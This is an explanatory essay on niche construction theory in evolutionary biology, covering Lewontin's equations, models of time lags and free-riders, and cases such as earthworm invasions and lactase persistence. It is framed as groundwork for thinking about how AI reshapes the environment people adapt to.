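# Niche Construction and AI: How AI Systems Change the Environment Humans Must Adapt To

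## What niche construction is

Niche construction is the process by which organisms change the conditions that determine which traits survive, in their own population or another. The idea comes from evolutionary biology, where researchers have spent some forty years studying what happens when one party changes the environment another must adapt to. Their work may also help in thinking about artificial intelligence, because AI systems are changing the work, information and skills that make up people's environment.

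The usual example of niche construction is the beaver, which dams a stream and creates a lake behind the dam. *Seven Reasons (Not) to Neglect Niche Construction* (Laland and Sterelny, 2006) describes how this also changes nutrient cycling, decomposition and the mix of plants along the banks. Beavers then have to live in these conditions, and a trait that helped them beside a running stream may not help in a lake. Selection happens when individuals with some heritable traits leave more offspring than individuals with others, and the conditions that determine which traits are favoured make up the selective environment. According to *Niche Construction* (Odling-Smee, Laland and Feldman, 2003), a dam probably changes selection on teeth, tails, feeding behaviour, disease and social life, among other things. The beaver is the constructor, and every organism that has to adapt to the lake, including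 the beaver and the fish, is a recipient.

### Lewontin's equations

Richard Lewontin, a Harvard population geneticist, thought evolutionary theory had causation running one way only. In the picture he attacked, the environment sets a problem, organisms vary, and the variants that solve the problem best leave the most offspring. He wrote the picture down as a pair of differential equations:

dO/dt = f(O, E)

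dE/dt = h(E)

O is the state of the organism, in practice the traits of an evolving population. E is the state of its environment, and t is time. dO/dt is therefore the rate at which the organism evolves, and dE/dt is the rate at which its environment changes. The letters f and h stand for unspecified rules that turn the quantities in brackets into a rate. (The 2003 book uses g for the second rule too, but a separate letter makes the next step easier to see.) In these equations, the organism's evolution depends on both the organism and the environment, while changes in the environment depend on the environment alone, as when ice ages begin and end regardless of what beavers do.

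A modeller can therefore solve the second equation without the first, then put the whole future of the climate into f to work out how evolution will proceed. Under Lewontin's correction, the modeller can no longer solve the second equation separately.

dO/dt = f(O, E)

dE/dt = g(O, E)

O now appears in both equations, and they must be solved together. Organisms' past activity has partly shaped the environment, which selects the organisms that come next.

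Since f and g could be almost anything, this is more a template than a model. Tanaka, Godfrey-Smith and Kerr (2021), in *The dual landscape model of adaptation and niche construction*, call it a heuristic and fill it in. They picture two landscapes over the same map, whose coordinates are a trait P and an environmental variable E. The height of the first, A, is fitness. The height of the second, C, has peaks at the environmental states that the organisms' activity tends to bring about. The population climbs A in the P direction while the environment climbs C in the E direction:

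dP/dt = μ ∂A/∂P

dE/dt = λ ∂C/∂E

μ and λ set the two speeds. In one of their examples, P is a pathogen's antigen, the feature that immune systems recognise, and E is the immune memory of its hosts. They set A = w(1 − e^(−(P−E)²/σ²)), which is low when the antigen resembles what hosts remember, and C = v e^(−(P−E)²/ρ²), which is high when memory matches the antigen. The constants w and v set how much the match matters to pathogen and host, and σ and ρ set how far immunity to one strain carries over to similar ones. Selection pushes P away from E, and the hosts' immune response pulls E toward P. The pathogen keeps adapting but never reaches a peak, because its own success changes the hosts' immune memory.

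### From critique to theory

The idea that organisms remake their surroundings predates Lewontin. Darwin wrote a book about earthworms and soil, and the physicist Erwin Schrödinger and the biologist Conrad Waddington both had versions of the idea in the 1950s. Lewontin stated it most sharply in his 1983 essay, where he described organisms building their environments from "the bits and pieces of the external world". But according to Laland, Matthews and Feldman (2016), in *An introduction to niche construction theory*, biologists largely took his essays as part of his campaign against adaptationism, the habit of explaining traits as solutions produced by natural selection.

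John Odling-Smee, an Oxford biologist, named niche construction in 1988. He also claimed that it is an evolutionary process and that organisms inherit a changed environment as well as genes. People have argued over both claims since. A short article by Odling-Smee, Laland and Feldman, *Niche Construction* (1996), brought the idea to a wide audience of biologists and described adaptation as "a two-way street". Their 2003 book, subtitled *The Neglected Process in Evolution*, supplied the definitions that most later work uses.

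### The kinds of niche construction

Ecologists mostly use "niche" for the conditions and resources that a species needs or can tolerate. In niche construction theory, it means the sum of the selection pressures acting on a population. *Defining the niche for niche construction* (Trappes, 2021) shows that these are not the same. Under the second definition, an organism that alters its surroundings constructs a niche only if this changes the selection pressures on some population. An organism can also construct a niche without building or digging anything, by moving elsewhere.

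An animal that migrates, disperses or picks a different habitat exposes itself to different selection, which is called relocation. Physically changing the place, as the beaver does, is called perturbation. Either kind can be inceptive or counteractive. Inceptive niche construction starts a new selection pressure, while counteractive niche construction wholly or partly cancels a past or ongoing change. *Types of niche construction*, a reference page on the theory, gives the example of wasps and bees that warm a cold nest by working their muscles and cool a hot one by leaving water droplets on it to evaporate. A bird that flies south before winter counteracts a change by relocation. Counteractive construction is conservative because it keeps conditions close to those the organism is already adapted to.

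Niche construction need not benefit the organism that does it. *Niche Construction Theory* (Odling-Smee, Erwin and colleagues, 2013) allows for both positive and negative effects on the constructor's fitness. The effects on other organisms can also be good or bad. Leaf-cutter ants destroy billions of dollars' worth of crops a year in Central and South America, but they also loosen and enrich the soil around their nests, which helps young plants take root where people have cleared the rainforest. An activity that helps the current generation may also have effects that build up and harm a later one.

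The theory is mainly about how surroundings select organisms, but surroundings also shape how an organism develops. Stotz (2017), in *Why developmental niche construction is not selective niche construction*, argues for keeping the two apart and gives the example of water fleas. Chemicals released by a predatory fly larva affect the fleas' development by causing them to grow a spiked helmet, while the larva exerts selection by eating the fleas without one.

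### Ecological inheritance

Beaver dams outlast the beavers that build them because families maintain them for decades. A young beaver is therefore born into a lake its ancestors made and is subject to the selection pressures that lake creates. Odling-Smee calls this legacy ecological inheritance.

Niche construction can have lasting effects on selection even when offspring do not inherit an environment from their parents. A spider's web rarely survives for long, but web spiders nearly always have one because each generation inherits the genes for building it. The web can then select for further traits. Spiders of the genus *Cyclosa*, for example, put dummy spiders in their webs, probably to divert birds. A cuckoo chick, by contrast, does inherit an environment, because its mother chooses the nest of another species for it. This has apparently favoured chicks that hatch early and throw out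 the host's eggs.

Unlike genes, which have to be copied, a changed environment only has to persist to be inherited, which is why Odling-Smee and colleagues compare it in the 2003 book to inheriting property. Organisms get their genes from their parents at the start of life, but they can inherit a changed environment at any age and from any neighbour, related or not. Offspring can also change the selection that their own parents face. In population-genetic models, these legacies can delay a population's response to selection, or keep it evolving in the same direction after the original selection has stopped.

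### Three criteria

Almost everything an organism does changes its surroundings a little, so the theory needs some way of telling when the change matters. Matthews and colleagues (2014), in *Under niche construction*, proposed criteria that Laland and colleagues simplify to three:

1. An organism significantly modifies environmental conditions.
2. The modification changes the selection pressures on a recipient.
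3. At least one recipient population evolves in response.

The first two criteria define niche construction. The third is a test for evolution by niche construction and is much harder to meet. Laland and colleagues concede that for many stock examples, such as nests and burrows, nobody has yet shown that the building affected the evolution of the builder or any other organism. They also cite cases that do have such evidence, including experiments in which niche construction evolved rapidly in microbes.

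The first criterion depends heavily on the word "significantly", which Laland and colleagues leave to the researcher's judgement. *Why is niche construction contentious?*, from the same website as the page on types, gives hoof prints as a borderline case. They count as niche construction only if the dents provide resources for other organisms and accumulate enough to affect selection on descendants.

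By design, the criteria do not require the change to be useful or intended, so by-products count. In the Negev desert, snails eat lichens that grow beneath the surface of limestone. They swallow rock to reach the lichens and excrete it as the beginnings of soil. By one estimate, they break down 0.7 to 1.1 metric tons of rock per hectare each year. Selection did not shape the snails to make soil, but their doing so affects the whole desert ecosystem. Laland and colleagues add that a beaver's dung, like its dam, might turn out to matter.

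Niche construction can also affect the evolution of organisms other than the constructor, including other species. For example, a plant may change the chemistry of the soil in a way that favours different genes in a second plant species or in a microbe. The first species then influences the evolution of the second through the soil, even though soil has no genes and cannot evolve.

### Two neighbouring ideas

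Richard Dawkins had already argued in 1982 that a gene's effects can reach beyond the body that carries it. On his account, the dam is an extended phenotype of beaver genes. Alleles (variants of a gene) that make for better dams spread because better dams help the beavers that carry them. This account is correct, but it covers only the dam's effect on dam-building genes. Niche construction theory also covers the dam's effects on genes unrelated to building, and it includes the selection the dam continues to exert after its builders die.

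The other difference is that Dawkins reserved his term for adaptations with a genetic basis, which excludes by-products and most learned behaviour. The Galápagos woodpecker finch, for example, learns to dig insects out of bark with a cactus spine. Even if there is no gene for using spines, the habit has probably favoured bills that can hold a tool. The best-known human case is dairy farming, which spread the ability of adults to digest milk. Extended phenotypes are thus the subset of niche construction that consists of adaptations.

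Ecologists use the term "ecosystem engineering" when organisms create, destroy or modify habitats, or control the supply of resources to other species. The 2003 book called it essentially the same thing as niche construction. Later work equates it more precisely with the half of niche construction that alters the environment, roughly the first criterion. Evidence that an animal engineers its ecosystem does not by itself show that selection on any organism has changed, although engineers with lasting effects are excellent candidates for niche construction, according to *Related concepts* (another page of the same website).

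### Is it an evolutionary process?

Biologists disagree about whether niche construction should count as an evolutionary process alongside natural selection. The most useful account of the disagreement is *The Niche Construction Perspective* (Scott-Phillips et al., 2014), a joint appraisal by Kevin Laland, an advocate, and four sceptics.

They agree that niche construction happens and affects evolution. They also agree that biologists studied it productively before it had a name, in work on sexual selection and on the coevolution of species, and that standard theory has the tools to study it. They accept that the new framework makes no prediction that standard theory could not, in principle, have made, though Laland adds that plenty of useful theories would fail that test.

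The sceptics, who probably speak for the majority, define an evolutionary process as one that changes gene frequencies. They count mutation and migration, which supply variation, and selection and drift (random change), which sort it. They argue that niche construction neither supplies nor sorts variation on its own. Dairying changed people's diet, and natural selection then changed their genes, just as it would have after a change in the climate. The sceptics therefore think it is a category error to call dairying an evolutionary process. They also object that selection reliably improves the fit between organism and environment, while niche construction can as easily worsen it. For example, parasites competing for a host's resources may kill the host sooner.

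Laland argues that organisms, unlike the climate, act on inherited or learned information, so they push their surroundings in consistent directions, with a strength that depends on how much they construct. He would count anything that systematically biases selection in this way as a process. He expects construction to help the constructor, at least in the short term, because selection or learning would weed out habits that on average harm the organism. The 2003 book adds that niche construction is not merely a product of earlier selection, because still earlier niche construction had partly shaped that selection, and so on back to the beginning of life.

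Much of this dispute is about the word "process". The sceptics' definition excludes niche construction from the start, and Trappes notes that one might suspect the advocates of defining "niche" so as to include it, though they say they chose their definition for simplicity. Whether construction tends to improve the fit is a better question because evidence could help answer it, though the two sides disagree about how easy this would be to measure. Edelaar, Otsuka and Luque (2022), in *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution*, still described the matter as hotly debated. Applying the idea to AI requires only what both sides accept, that one party's activity can change what another has to adapt to.

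## How a changed environment alters selection over time

Lewontin's equations don't specify how long an altered environment lasts or how strongly it affects selection. Both influence how long a population's response lags behind the activity that caused it. Biologists have worked out these delays most fully in a model with two genes, one that alters the environment and one that responds to it.

### A model with two genes

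*The evolutionary consequences of niche construction* (Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman, 1996) models two genes. The first has variants E and e, and carriers of E add to some resource in the environment. The second has variants A and a, which do not affect the resource, but how well each serves its carrier depends on how much of the resource there is. Earthworms, an example Odling-Smee and colleagues used the same year, can illustrate the model. The first gene might affect how a worm processes soil, and the second might affect how much mucus it secretes. The best amount of mucus depends on the soil that earlier worms have left behind.

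The amount of the resource, R, runs from 0 to 1. In the simplest version, it is the average frequency of E over the last n generations:

R_t = (x_t + x_{t−1} + … + x_{t−n+1}) / n

Here x is the frequency of E and t is the current generation. The number n measures how long the effects of construction last. Three years later, Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman (1999), in *Evolutionary consequences of niche construction and their implications for ecology*, let the resource also renew itself and run down without any help from the organisms. In the notation of a later paper by the same three, *Cultural niche construction and human evolution* (2001), the rule is:

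R_t = k₁R_{t−1}(1 − c·x_t) + k₂x_t + k₃

A share k₁ of the previous generation's resource survives, constructors add k₂x_t, and an amount k₃, such as rainfall, arrives regardless of what the organisms do. If the constructors use up the resource instead of supplying it, k₂ is zero and c measures how much they use.

R then enters the fitness of each genotype. Every individual carries two copies of the second gene, so there are three genotypes:

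w(AA) = v·g₁ + εR

w(Aa) = v + ε√(R(1 − R))

w(aa) = v·g₂ + ε(1 − R)

The first term in each line is selection from the rest of the environment, where v is the effect of the individual's first gene, and g₁ and g₂ are the effects of AA and aa relative to Aa. The second term is selection from the resource, and ε sets its strength. If the rest of the environment is neutral (v = g₁ = g₂ = 1) and ε is 0.3, the fitnesses are:

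| R | AA | Aa | aa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.03 | 1.09 | 1.27 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 1.27 | 1.09 | 1.03 |

Selection favours a when the resource is scarce (R < 0.5) and A when it is common (R > 0.5). If ε is negative, the two alleles swap roles. The threshold is 0.5 because the chosen functions are symmetric, not because of any fact about worms or soil, and a different choice would put it elsewhere.

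A switch like this can turn a gradual difference in the environment into an abrupt one in the population. Han and Hui (2014), in *Niche Construction on Environmental Gradients*, applied the same fitness rules to a 200-by-200 grid with one individual per cell, and made the resource's renewal rate rise smoothly toward the top. The genotypes still formed bands with sharp borders. Some banding appeared even without niche construction, and stronger construction moved the borders toward the poorer end of the grid.

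### Lags, momentum and inertia

To see the delays, suppose n is 10 and everyone starts constructing in the same generation, after a long time in which nobody did. R starts at 0, so selection favours a. R rises to 0.1 after one generation and to 0.5 after five, when selection on the second gene stops. From the sixth generation, selection favours A. If everyone stops constructing once R has reached 1, R takes five generations to fall back to 0.5, and selection continues to favour A until then.

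When n is 100, each delay lasts fifty generations, or more than a thousand years for humans. The delay before A gains its advantage is a time lag. The continued spread of A after construction stops is called evolutionary momentum.

Short episodes of construction also have less effect on a long-lasting environment. If everyone constructs for forty generations and then stops, R never gets above 0.4 when n is 100, and selection never changes direction. When n is 10, the same forty generations give A an advantage for thirty-nine generations, the last four of them after construction has ended. In the full model, E has to spread first, which usually takes many generations and lengthens the lag.

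The third effect is inertia, in which a population hardly responds to new selection or takes unusually long to leave a state it has settled into. One cause, which Odling-Smee and colleagues point out, is that a population can lose the variation it needs before selection turns around. Under the fitness rules above, if A starts at 1% of the gene copies, ε is 0.3, and everyone begins constructing, A falls to about 0.7% before selection turns in its favour when n is 10, and to about 0.01% when n is 100. A population of 1,000 has 2,000 copies of the gene, so 1% is twenty copies and 0.01% is less than one. With n at 100, A has therefore probably disappeared by the time the environment suits it, and it can return only by mutation or migration. This is a simple case of hysteresis, because switching construction off and on again would not bring A back.

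Under the plain average, the environment takes as long to recover as it took to change, but recovery can take longer when the resource has its own rates of renewal and loss. With one set of values that Laland and colleagues use for organisms that deplete a resource (k₁ = 0.9, k₃ = 0.1 and c = 0.5), R settles at 1 when no organisms deplete it. If everyone starts depleting it, R drops to 0.55 in one generation and 0.35 in the next, then settles at about 0.18. If everyone then stops, R rises to 0.26, 0.34, 0.40 and 0.46 over the next four generations and passes one half in the fifth. Selection changes direction when R crosses one half, which happens within two generations of depletion but takes five generations to reverse after depletion stops.

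Past contributions can also count unequally. *Niche construction in quantitative traits* (Fogarty and Wade, 2022) models traits that vary continuously, like body size, with the effect of each past generation fading by a constant factor. Fogarty and Wade mention equal weighting and a primacy effect, where the earliest contributions count most, as alternatives, and think the choice should depend on the ecology of the case. They also found that, besides causing lags, an altered environment can change a trait's heritability, the share of its variation that comes from inherited differences. This change alone can considerably affect how fast the trait responds to selection.

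### How a harmful allele can win

In the 1996 and 1999 papers, construction can fix an allele that would otherwise be harmful, meaning that every other variant disappears. If the rest of the environment gives AA a fitness of 1.1, Aa 1 and aa 0.9, A takes over when the resource has no effect. If constructors exhaust a nonrenewable resource, so that R falls to 0, and ε stays at 0.3, the fitness of aa rises to 1.2, while those of AA and Aa are unchanged.

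Individuals with one copy of each allele now do worst, so the outcome depends on the starting allele frequencies. If A starts at less than two-thirds of the gene copies, allele a replaces it, even though the rest of the environment still selects against a as strongly as before.

Construction can also preserve both alleles where one would otherwise have replaced the other. With the same outside selection, a negative ε of −0.3 and an abundant resource (R = 1), the fitnesses are 0.8 for AA, 1 for Aa and 0.9 for aa. Because Aa has the highest fitness, neither allele disappears, and the frequency of A settles at one-third. Laland and colleagues found that even small amounts of construction, or construction that only weakly affects the resource, could significantly alter the outcome.

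### When people learn to construct

Humans learn most of the ways they change their environment. In the 2001 paper, E is therefore a practice that children learn from their parents, while A and a are still alleles. If both parents have the practice, the child normally has it too. If only one does, the child adopts it with probability b. At b = 0.5, transmission alone does not make the practice more or less common, and the results mostly match those of the genetic model.

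With other values of b, the practice can spread or vanish because children prefer or avoid it, regardless of how it affects survival. In one case, people with the practice have a fitness of 1.1 and people without it 0.9, but the practice dies out because only a quarter of the children of mixed couples adopt it. This bias can make the effect of construction on genes much larger or much smaller than if the constructing trait were genetic, depending on which variant the children prefer.

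Lags are also usually shorter, since a practice can spread through a population faster than a gene. Selection will carry A to fixation once the practice has spread far enough to push R past one half, even if the practice never becomes universal. Lags can still be long when the bias is weak. At b = 0.49, for example, the practice changes so slowly that selection can work in the old direction for a very long time, and the allele that the new conditions will eventually favour may by then have fallen below one copy in ten million.

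Children in this model learn only from their parents. People also learn from friends, teachers and strangers, so practices could spread even faster than they do in the model.

### Free-riders and monopolies

So far, everyone has been able to use the resource, including individuals who did nothing to build it. These free-riders can put into reproduction the time and energy that builders put into construction. *Diversity, Dilemmas, and Monopolies of Niche Construction* (2009), by David Krakauer, Karen Page and Douglas Erwin, models organisms that divide their effort between the two. What they construct raises the number of individuals the environment can support. If all of them share it, competition tends to eliminate the constructors, and the constructed niche disappears with them. Krakauer, Page and Erwin call this the dilemma of niche construction.

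A calculation much simpler than their equations shows why. Suppose each builder creates 5 units of benefit, which a large population shares equally, and loses 1 unit by building. If a fraction x of the population builds, everyone receives 5x, but builders also lose 1. Free-riders, who don't build, are therefore ahead by 1 at every value of x, so they spread. Selection moves the population from all builders, who get 4 units each, to all free-riders, who get nothing.

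If builders keep a fraction m of what they build and share the rest, a builder gets 5m + 5(1 − m)x − 1 and a free-rider gets 5(1 − m)x. The difference is 5m − 1, so a partial monopoly is enough for builders to do better than free-riders, as long as they keep more than a fifth of what they build.

In the model by Krakauer and his coauthors, builders can benefit more than others from what they build, either because they live closer to it or because they are better at exploiting it. Either advantage can stabilise construction, and different types of builder may then coexist. The model is limited, as Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023) note in *Dynamics of niche construction in adaptable populations evolving in diverse environments*, because all its niches are identical and its organisms cannot adjust to conditions within their own lifetimes.

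Many animals monopolise what they build. A burrowing animal occupies its burrow as soon as it has dug it, and social spiders keep their webs for themselves and their offspring. But the ability to keep others out need not go with the ability to build. *Pleiotropy allows the evolutionary maintenance of positive niche construction*, an article from the Extended Evolutionary Synthesis research programme, points out that free-riders can evolve that are good at getting at the resource but build nothing. Pleiotropy, in which one gene has several effects, is a more reliable safeguard because a free-rider that lost the gene for building would also lose something else it needs.

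Delay makes the dilemma harder, because those who benefit may live long after the builder has died. Selection can still act on these posthumous effects if they fall on individuals who are likely to continue the builder's own lineage (Lehmann, 2007). It can then favour construction that does the builder more harm than good during its lifetime. By the same reasoning, selection does little to restrain a builder whose damage falls on other lineages or species.

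As monopoly (m) increases in the example, builders become more secure but free-riders receive less, and at m = 1 free-riders receive nothing. A monopoly that keeps a constructor building therefore may not be good for others who must live in the environment the constructor has changed.

### How fast a population can keep up

The resource in the two-gene model eventually stabilizes, but some environments keep changing in the same direction, and their populations may never catch up. *Adaptation, Plasticity, and Extinction in a Changing Environment* (Chevin, Lande and Mace, 2010) works out how fast such an environment can change before the population dies out.

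The model has a single trait, such as the date on which a bird lays its eggs, and the best value of that trait shifts as the environment changes. The environment, in this case the spring temperature, changes at a steady rate η, and the best laying date moves by B days for each degree of warming. The birds also shift their laying by b days per degree without any genetic change, a response called phenotypic plasticity. For laying to keep pace with the best date, genetic change must make up the remaining B − b days per degree.

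If a generation lasts T years, evolution has to move the average date by |B − b|ηT days per generation. How far it does move depends on how far behind the birds are. If the average is L days from the best date, the response per generation is h²σ²γL. Here σ² is the variance of laying dates, h² is the heritability, and γ measures how sharply fitness falls away from the best date. Birds that are further behind face stronger selection and evolve faster. The lag therefore grows until the two speeds match, and afterwards the population follows the moving target at a constant distance:

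L = |B − b|ηT / (h²σ²γ)

The population can live with this lag as long as it still replaces itself. A perfectly adapted population would grow at a rate r_max per year, and a lag of L reduces this by γL²/(2T). Setting growth to zero and solving for η gives the critical rate of environmental change:

η_c = √(2·r_max·γ / T) · h²σ² / |B − b|

Suppose, with invented but plausible numbers, that r_max is 0.2 per year, T is 2 years, γ is 0.002, σ² is 25 and h² is 0.2. Suppose also that the best laying date moves 5 days per degree, and plasticity covers 3 of those days. The square root is then 0.02, h²σ² is 5 and |B − b| is 2, so η_c is 0.05 °C per year, or half a degree per decade. At that rate the birds lay 20 days away from the best date and only just replace themselves. If warming stays above that rate, the population shrinks to extinction, even though no single year's warming would have done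 it much harm.

Without plasticity, the same birds could tolerate only 0.2 °C per decade. Halving the heritable variation halves the critical rate. Doubling the generation time to four years, with everything else fixed, lowers it to about 0.35 °C per decade. Chevin and colleagues expect species with long generations generally to be at greater risk. Plasticity can itself lower r_max, and if it lowers it enough, a moderate amount of plasticity is best.

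The formula assumes that the birds cannot move elsewhere, that the genetic variance stays constant, and that chance fluctuations and inbreeding do not matter. It also assumes that the environment shifts the best value of the trait without changing the strength of selection. Few biologists had measured B, and Chevin and colleagues say hardly anyone had tested this last assumption.

In this model the change comes from outside, but organisms can alter η themselves. Counteractive construction slows the change a population experiences, so Laland and colleagues expect good niche constructors to evolve less in response to a changing climate than poor ones. Other construction speeds up change for the constructor or its neighbours.

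Nisioti and Moulin-Frier simulated organisms that could evolve their tolerance of different conditions, their mutation rate and how much they changed their environment. Each generation inherited half of the constructed change left by the last and added its own. In a world with only one niche, the organisms made their environment so variable that they could not adapt fast enough, and mass extinctions followed. This did not happen in worlds with many different niches. The study compared one niche with many using a single run of each, so the comparison is evidence that a population can change its environment faster than it can adapt, but weaker evidence of how often this would happen.

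### What depends on genes

The equations for R involve genetics only through the frequency of E, and E can be a learned practice, so they apply to any stock that people add to and that wears out. For example, the number of experienced surgeons depends on how many trainees hospitals took on over the past few decades. If hospitals stopped training surgeons because machines did the trainees' work, experienced surgeons would remain for years. If the hospitals then resumed training, they would wait years for new ones. The model's lag carries over to such cases because it comes from the way a stock builds up and wears out, but the length of the lag and the switch at one half do not carry over.

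The free-rider result holds whenever the more rewarding strategy spreads, whether by imitation or by reproduction. Unlike spiders, people can tax free-riders, pay builders or grant patents, so the dilemma constrains institutions less than it constrains genes.

The loss of an allele is more specific to genetics. Once the last copy is gone, a population can regain it only through mutation or migration, whereas people can sometimes recover a forgotten skill from books, recordings or a neighbouring country. The fixation thresholds above depend on random mating and on each individual having two copies of a gene, and skills and organisations have no equivalent of either.

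The critical rate is the hardest of these ideas to apply to people. In Chevin's model a population adapts genetically only through differences in survival and reproduction, while people can retrain mid-career, copy strangers and prepare for changes that have not happened yet. People who fall behind in a changing economy do not usually die, so the harm from a lag would have to be something else, such as lost income or influence. It seems reasonable to expect by analogy that institutions with slow turnover and little variety will have more trouble with fast change. But it is hard to say what h²σ² would be for a profession or a court system, and the critical rate cannot be calculated without it.

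## Cases from ecology and human evolution

In the models, a population either keeps up with a changed environment or falls behind. Some real populations instead retreated to places the change did not reach, and some came to rely on the constructor for things they had once done themselves. The evidence varies a lot, since some of these changes happened in the last century and one happened before animals existed.

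### Oxygen and earthworms

Cyanobacteria are bacteria that photosynthesise as plants do, giving off oxygen as waste. For a long time, iron in the sea and gases from volcanoes used up this oxygen, but about 2.4 billion years ago it began to build up in the air. Geologists date the change using sulphur in old rocks. Without oxygen in the air, sunlight sorts sulphur isotopes into an unusual pattern, which disappears from rocks laid down after about that time.

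Many of the microbes alive then probably had little defence against oxygen, which damages unprotected cells. Biologists often describe the result as a mass extinction, but microbes leave too few fossils to count the losses. Some lineages that cannot tolerate oxygen still live in deep mud and in animals' guts. Others, including the ancestors of animals, evolved to use it. A cell that uses oxygen gets roughly fifteen times as much energy from a molecule of sugar as it would from fermentation. The cyanobacteria got their energy from sunlight, so harm to their neighbours probably did little to slow them down.

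Earthworms have excluded other species much more recently. Ice sheets once covered most of Canada and the northern United States, and the forests that grew after the ice melted had no earthworms. Leaves rotted slowly there and formed a thick layer in which many native plants take root. European settlers brought worms in soil and around the roots of plants, and anglers spread them further by dumping bait. Ecologists in Minnesota have followed invasions advancing by roughly 5 to 10 metres a year and compared the ground on either side of the front. Behind the front, worms had eaten much of the leaf layer, and many native herbs and tree seedlings had become scarce. Deer eat the same plants, so worms may not account for the whole decline.

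A front moving at that speed takes a century or more to cross a kilometre. But a herb can't move, and the ground around it changes within a few years of the worms arriving.

The change suits the worms. Laland and Brown (2006), in *Niche Construction, Human Behavior, and the Adaptive-Lag Hypothesis*, point out that earthworms still have much of the physiology of their aquatic ancestors. They can live on land because their burrowing and casting alter the soil so that they can draw water from it. The forest herbs have to live in soil that the worms have altered to fit their own bodies.

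### Milk

Babies digest lactose, the sugar in milk, with an enzyme called lactase. Most people stop making much of it during childhood, as other mammals do. Roughly a third of people keep making it, according to *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, and this trait, lactase persistence, has evolved in several populations within the last 10,000 years. The usual explanation is that dairy farming made milk available, adults who could digest it were better fed, and their descendants relied more on milk, which strengthened selection for the trait.

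Evershed and colleagues tested this explanation in *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe* (2022). They collected 6,899 residues of animal fat from broken pots at 554 sites and used the share that came from milk to map milk use from 7000 BC to AD 1500. They then used DNA from more than 1,700 ancient people to examine how well different histories of selection predicted the spread of the main European allele for lactase persistence. If the usual explanation were right, selection should have been stronger where and when people used more milk.

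A model in which selection followed milk use explained the spread of the lactase persistence allele no better than one in which selection stayed constant everywhere. People in much of Europe were using milk from the start of farming, when almost none of them had the allele. The earliest known carrier lived around 4700–4600 BC, and the allele did not become common until about 2000 BC. The constant selection strength that fit best was between 1.1% and 1.7% per 28-year generation. If the ratio of persistence alleles to other alleles grows by 1.4% a generation, the allele takes about 7,500 years to go from 1% to 30%.

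Evershed and colleagues also looked at living people, using the UK Biobank, a large database of genetic and health records. About 92% of the people without lactase persistence drank ordinary milk, compared with 93% of those with it. The allele had no meaningful effect on how long people lived or how many children they had. So for healthy, well-fed adults who lack lactase persistence, drinking milk seems to be at worst a nuisance.

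But diarrhoea can kill someone who is starving or already ill. Evershed and colleagues suggest that people without lactase died during famines, when they had little to eat except fresh milk, or from infections that milk made worse. They used swings in population size as a measure of famine and settlement density as a measure of disease. The genetic data were 689 times more probable if selection followed the population swings than if it was constant, and 284 times more probable if it followed settlement density. Both measures are indirect, and a model in which selection varied with sunlight also fit the data better than constant selection. That result may support the older idea that milk helped people absorb calcium where they got little vitamin D from the sun. The evidence against milk use as the driver is therefore stronger than the evidence for any one alternative.

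Dairying was still necessary, since an adult who never has milk gains nothing from being able to digest lactose, but the explanation of its role has changed. Farming supplied the milk and also supported the crowded settlements in which disease spread, so people probably created more than one part of the danger.

People could also use milk without evolving lactose tolerance. Cheese contains less lactose than fresh milk, and *Detection of dairy products from multiple taxa in Late Neolithic pottery* discusses the proposal that early farmers made it partly for that reason. Callaway (2022) notes in *How Humans' Ability to Digest Milk Evolved from Famine and Disease* that milk drinking is widespread on the Mongolian steppe, although lactose tolerance has never been common there. Researchers do not fully understand how people there manage it.

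### Starch and malaria

Saliva contains amylase, an enzyme that starts breaking down starch, and people differ in how many copies they have of AMY1, the gene for it. Laland and colleagues give the farming and eating of starchy foods as another case of cultural practices affecting which genes are selected. They cite a 2007 study by George Perry and colleagues, which found that 70% of people from populations with starchy diets had at least six copies, compared with 37% of people from populations that ate little starch. But the study covered only seven populations, and one of the starch-eating groups was the Hadza of Tanzania, who mostly gathered tubers instead of farming. The pattern therefore fits selection by diet better than selection by farming, and it does not show how extra copies helped people survive.

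The sickle-cell allele has a much clearer benefit, because one copy protects against malaria, though two copies cause sickle-cell disease. Laland and Brown describe Kwa-speaking yam farmers in West Africa who cut clearings in the forest. Water stood in the clearings, mosquitoes bred in it, and malaria became more common. The allele then became more frequent among these farmers than among Kwa speakers who farmed differently.

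Laland and Brown say that evolution restored the fit between people and environment. It did so only in part, as a standard calculation shows. Let people with one copy of S have a fitness of 1, people with none 1 − s because of malaria, and people with two 1 − t because of sickle-cell disease. Selection moves the frequency of S to

q = s / (s + t)

Suppose malaria reduces the fitness of people without the allele by 10%, and people with two copies die before having children, as most did before modern medicine. Then s is 0.1, t is 1 and q is about 9%. The population's average fitness is 1 − st/(s + t), or about 0.91. It was 1 before malaria, and 0.90 after malaria arrived but before S appeared. With these numbers, natural selection has restored less than a tenth of the fitness lost to malaria, and about one child in 120 is born with sickle-cell disease.

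The allele also persists after it stops being useful. If malaria disappeared and nothing else changed, the frequency of S would take about eleven generations, or some three hundred years, to fall by half, because most copies are in people who carry only one and are healthy. This is the evolutionary lag described in the previous section, except that the delay here is in the genes rather than the environment.

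### Crops and livestock

When wild wheat ripens, its ears break apart and scatter the grain. A few plants have a mutation that keeps the grain on the stalk, and in the wild they leave very few offspring because their seeds don't disperse. People harvesting wheat gathered more grain from these plants and sowed some of it the next year. Farmers now dispersed the seeds, which made them part of the wheat's selective environment, and the mutation could spread without anyone intending it. Archaeologists can tell the two kinds of wheat apart by the scars on ancient grain, and in the Near East the change from one to the other took roughly two thousand years.

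Modern maize cannot spread its own seeds either, because they stay tightly attached to a cob inside a husk. Domestic silk moths can no longer fly. But domestication does not always leave an animal unable to live without people. Pigs, cats and pigeons often do well after escaping.

Domesticated animals have done very well if success is measured by population. More than 20 billion chickens are alive at any time, far more than their wild relatives could ever have reached, because farmers need them. But that need has not given the birds good lives. Most chickens raised for meat are slaughtered at around six weeks old, and breeders have made them grow so fast that many have trouble walking.

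### Losing an ability that someone else supplies

Wheat lost the ability to scatter its grain because farmers did it instead. Ellers, Kiers and colleagues named this kind of change compensated trait loss in *Ecological interactions drive evolutionary loss of traits* (2012). An organism loses an ability genetically, but an ecological partner still provides its function. Ellers and colleagues distinguish this from cases like cave fish losing their sight, where the organism no longer needs the function.

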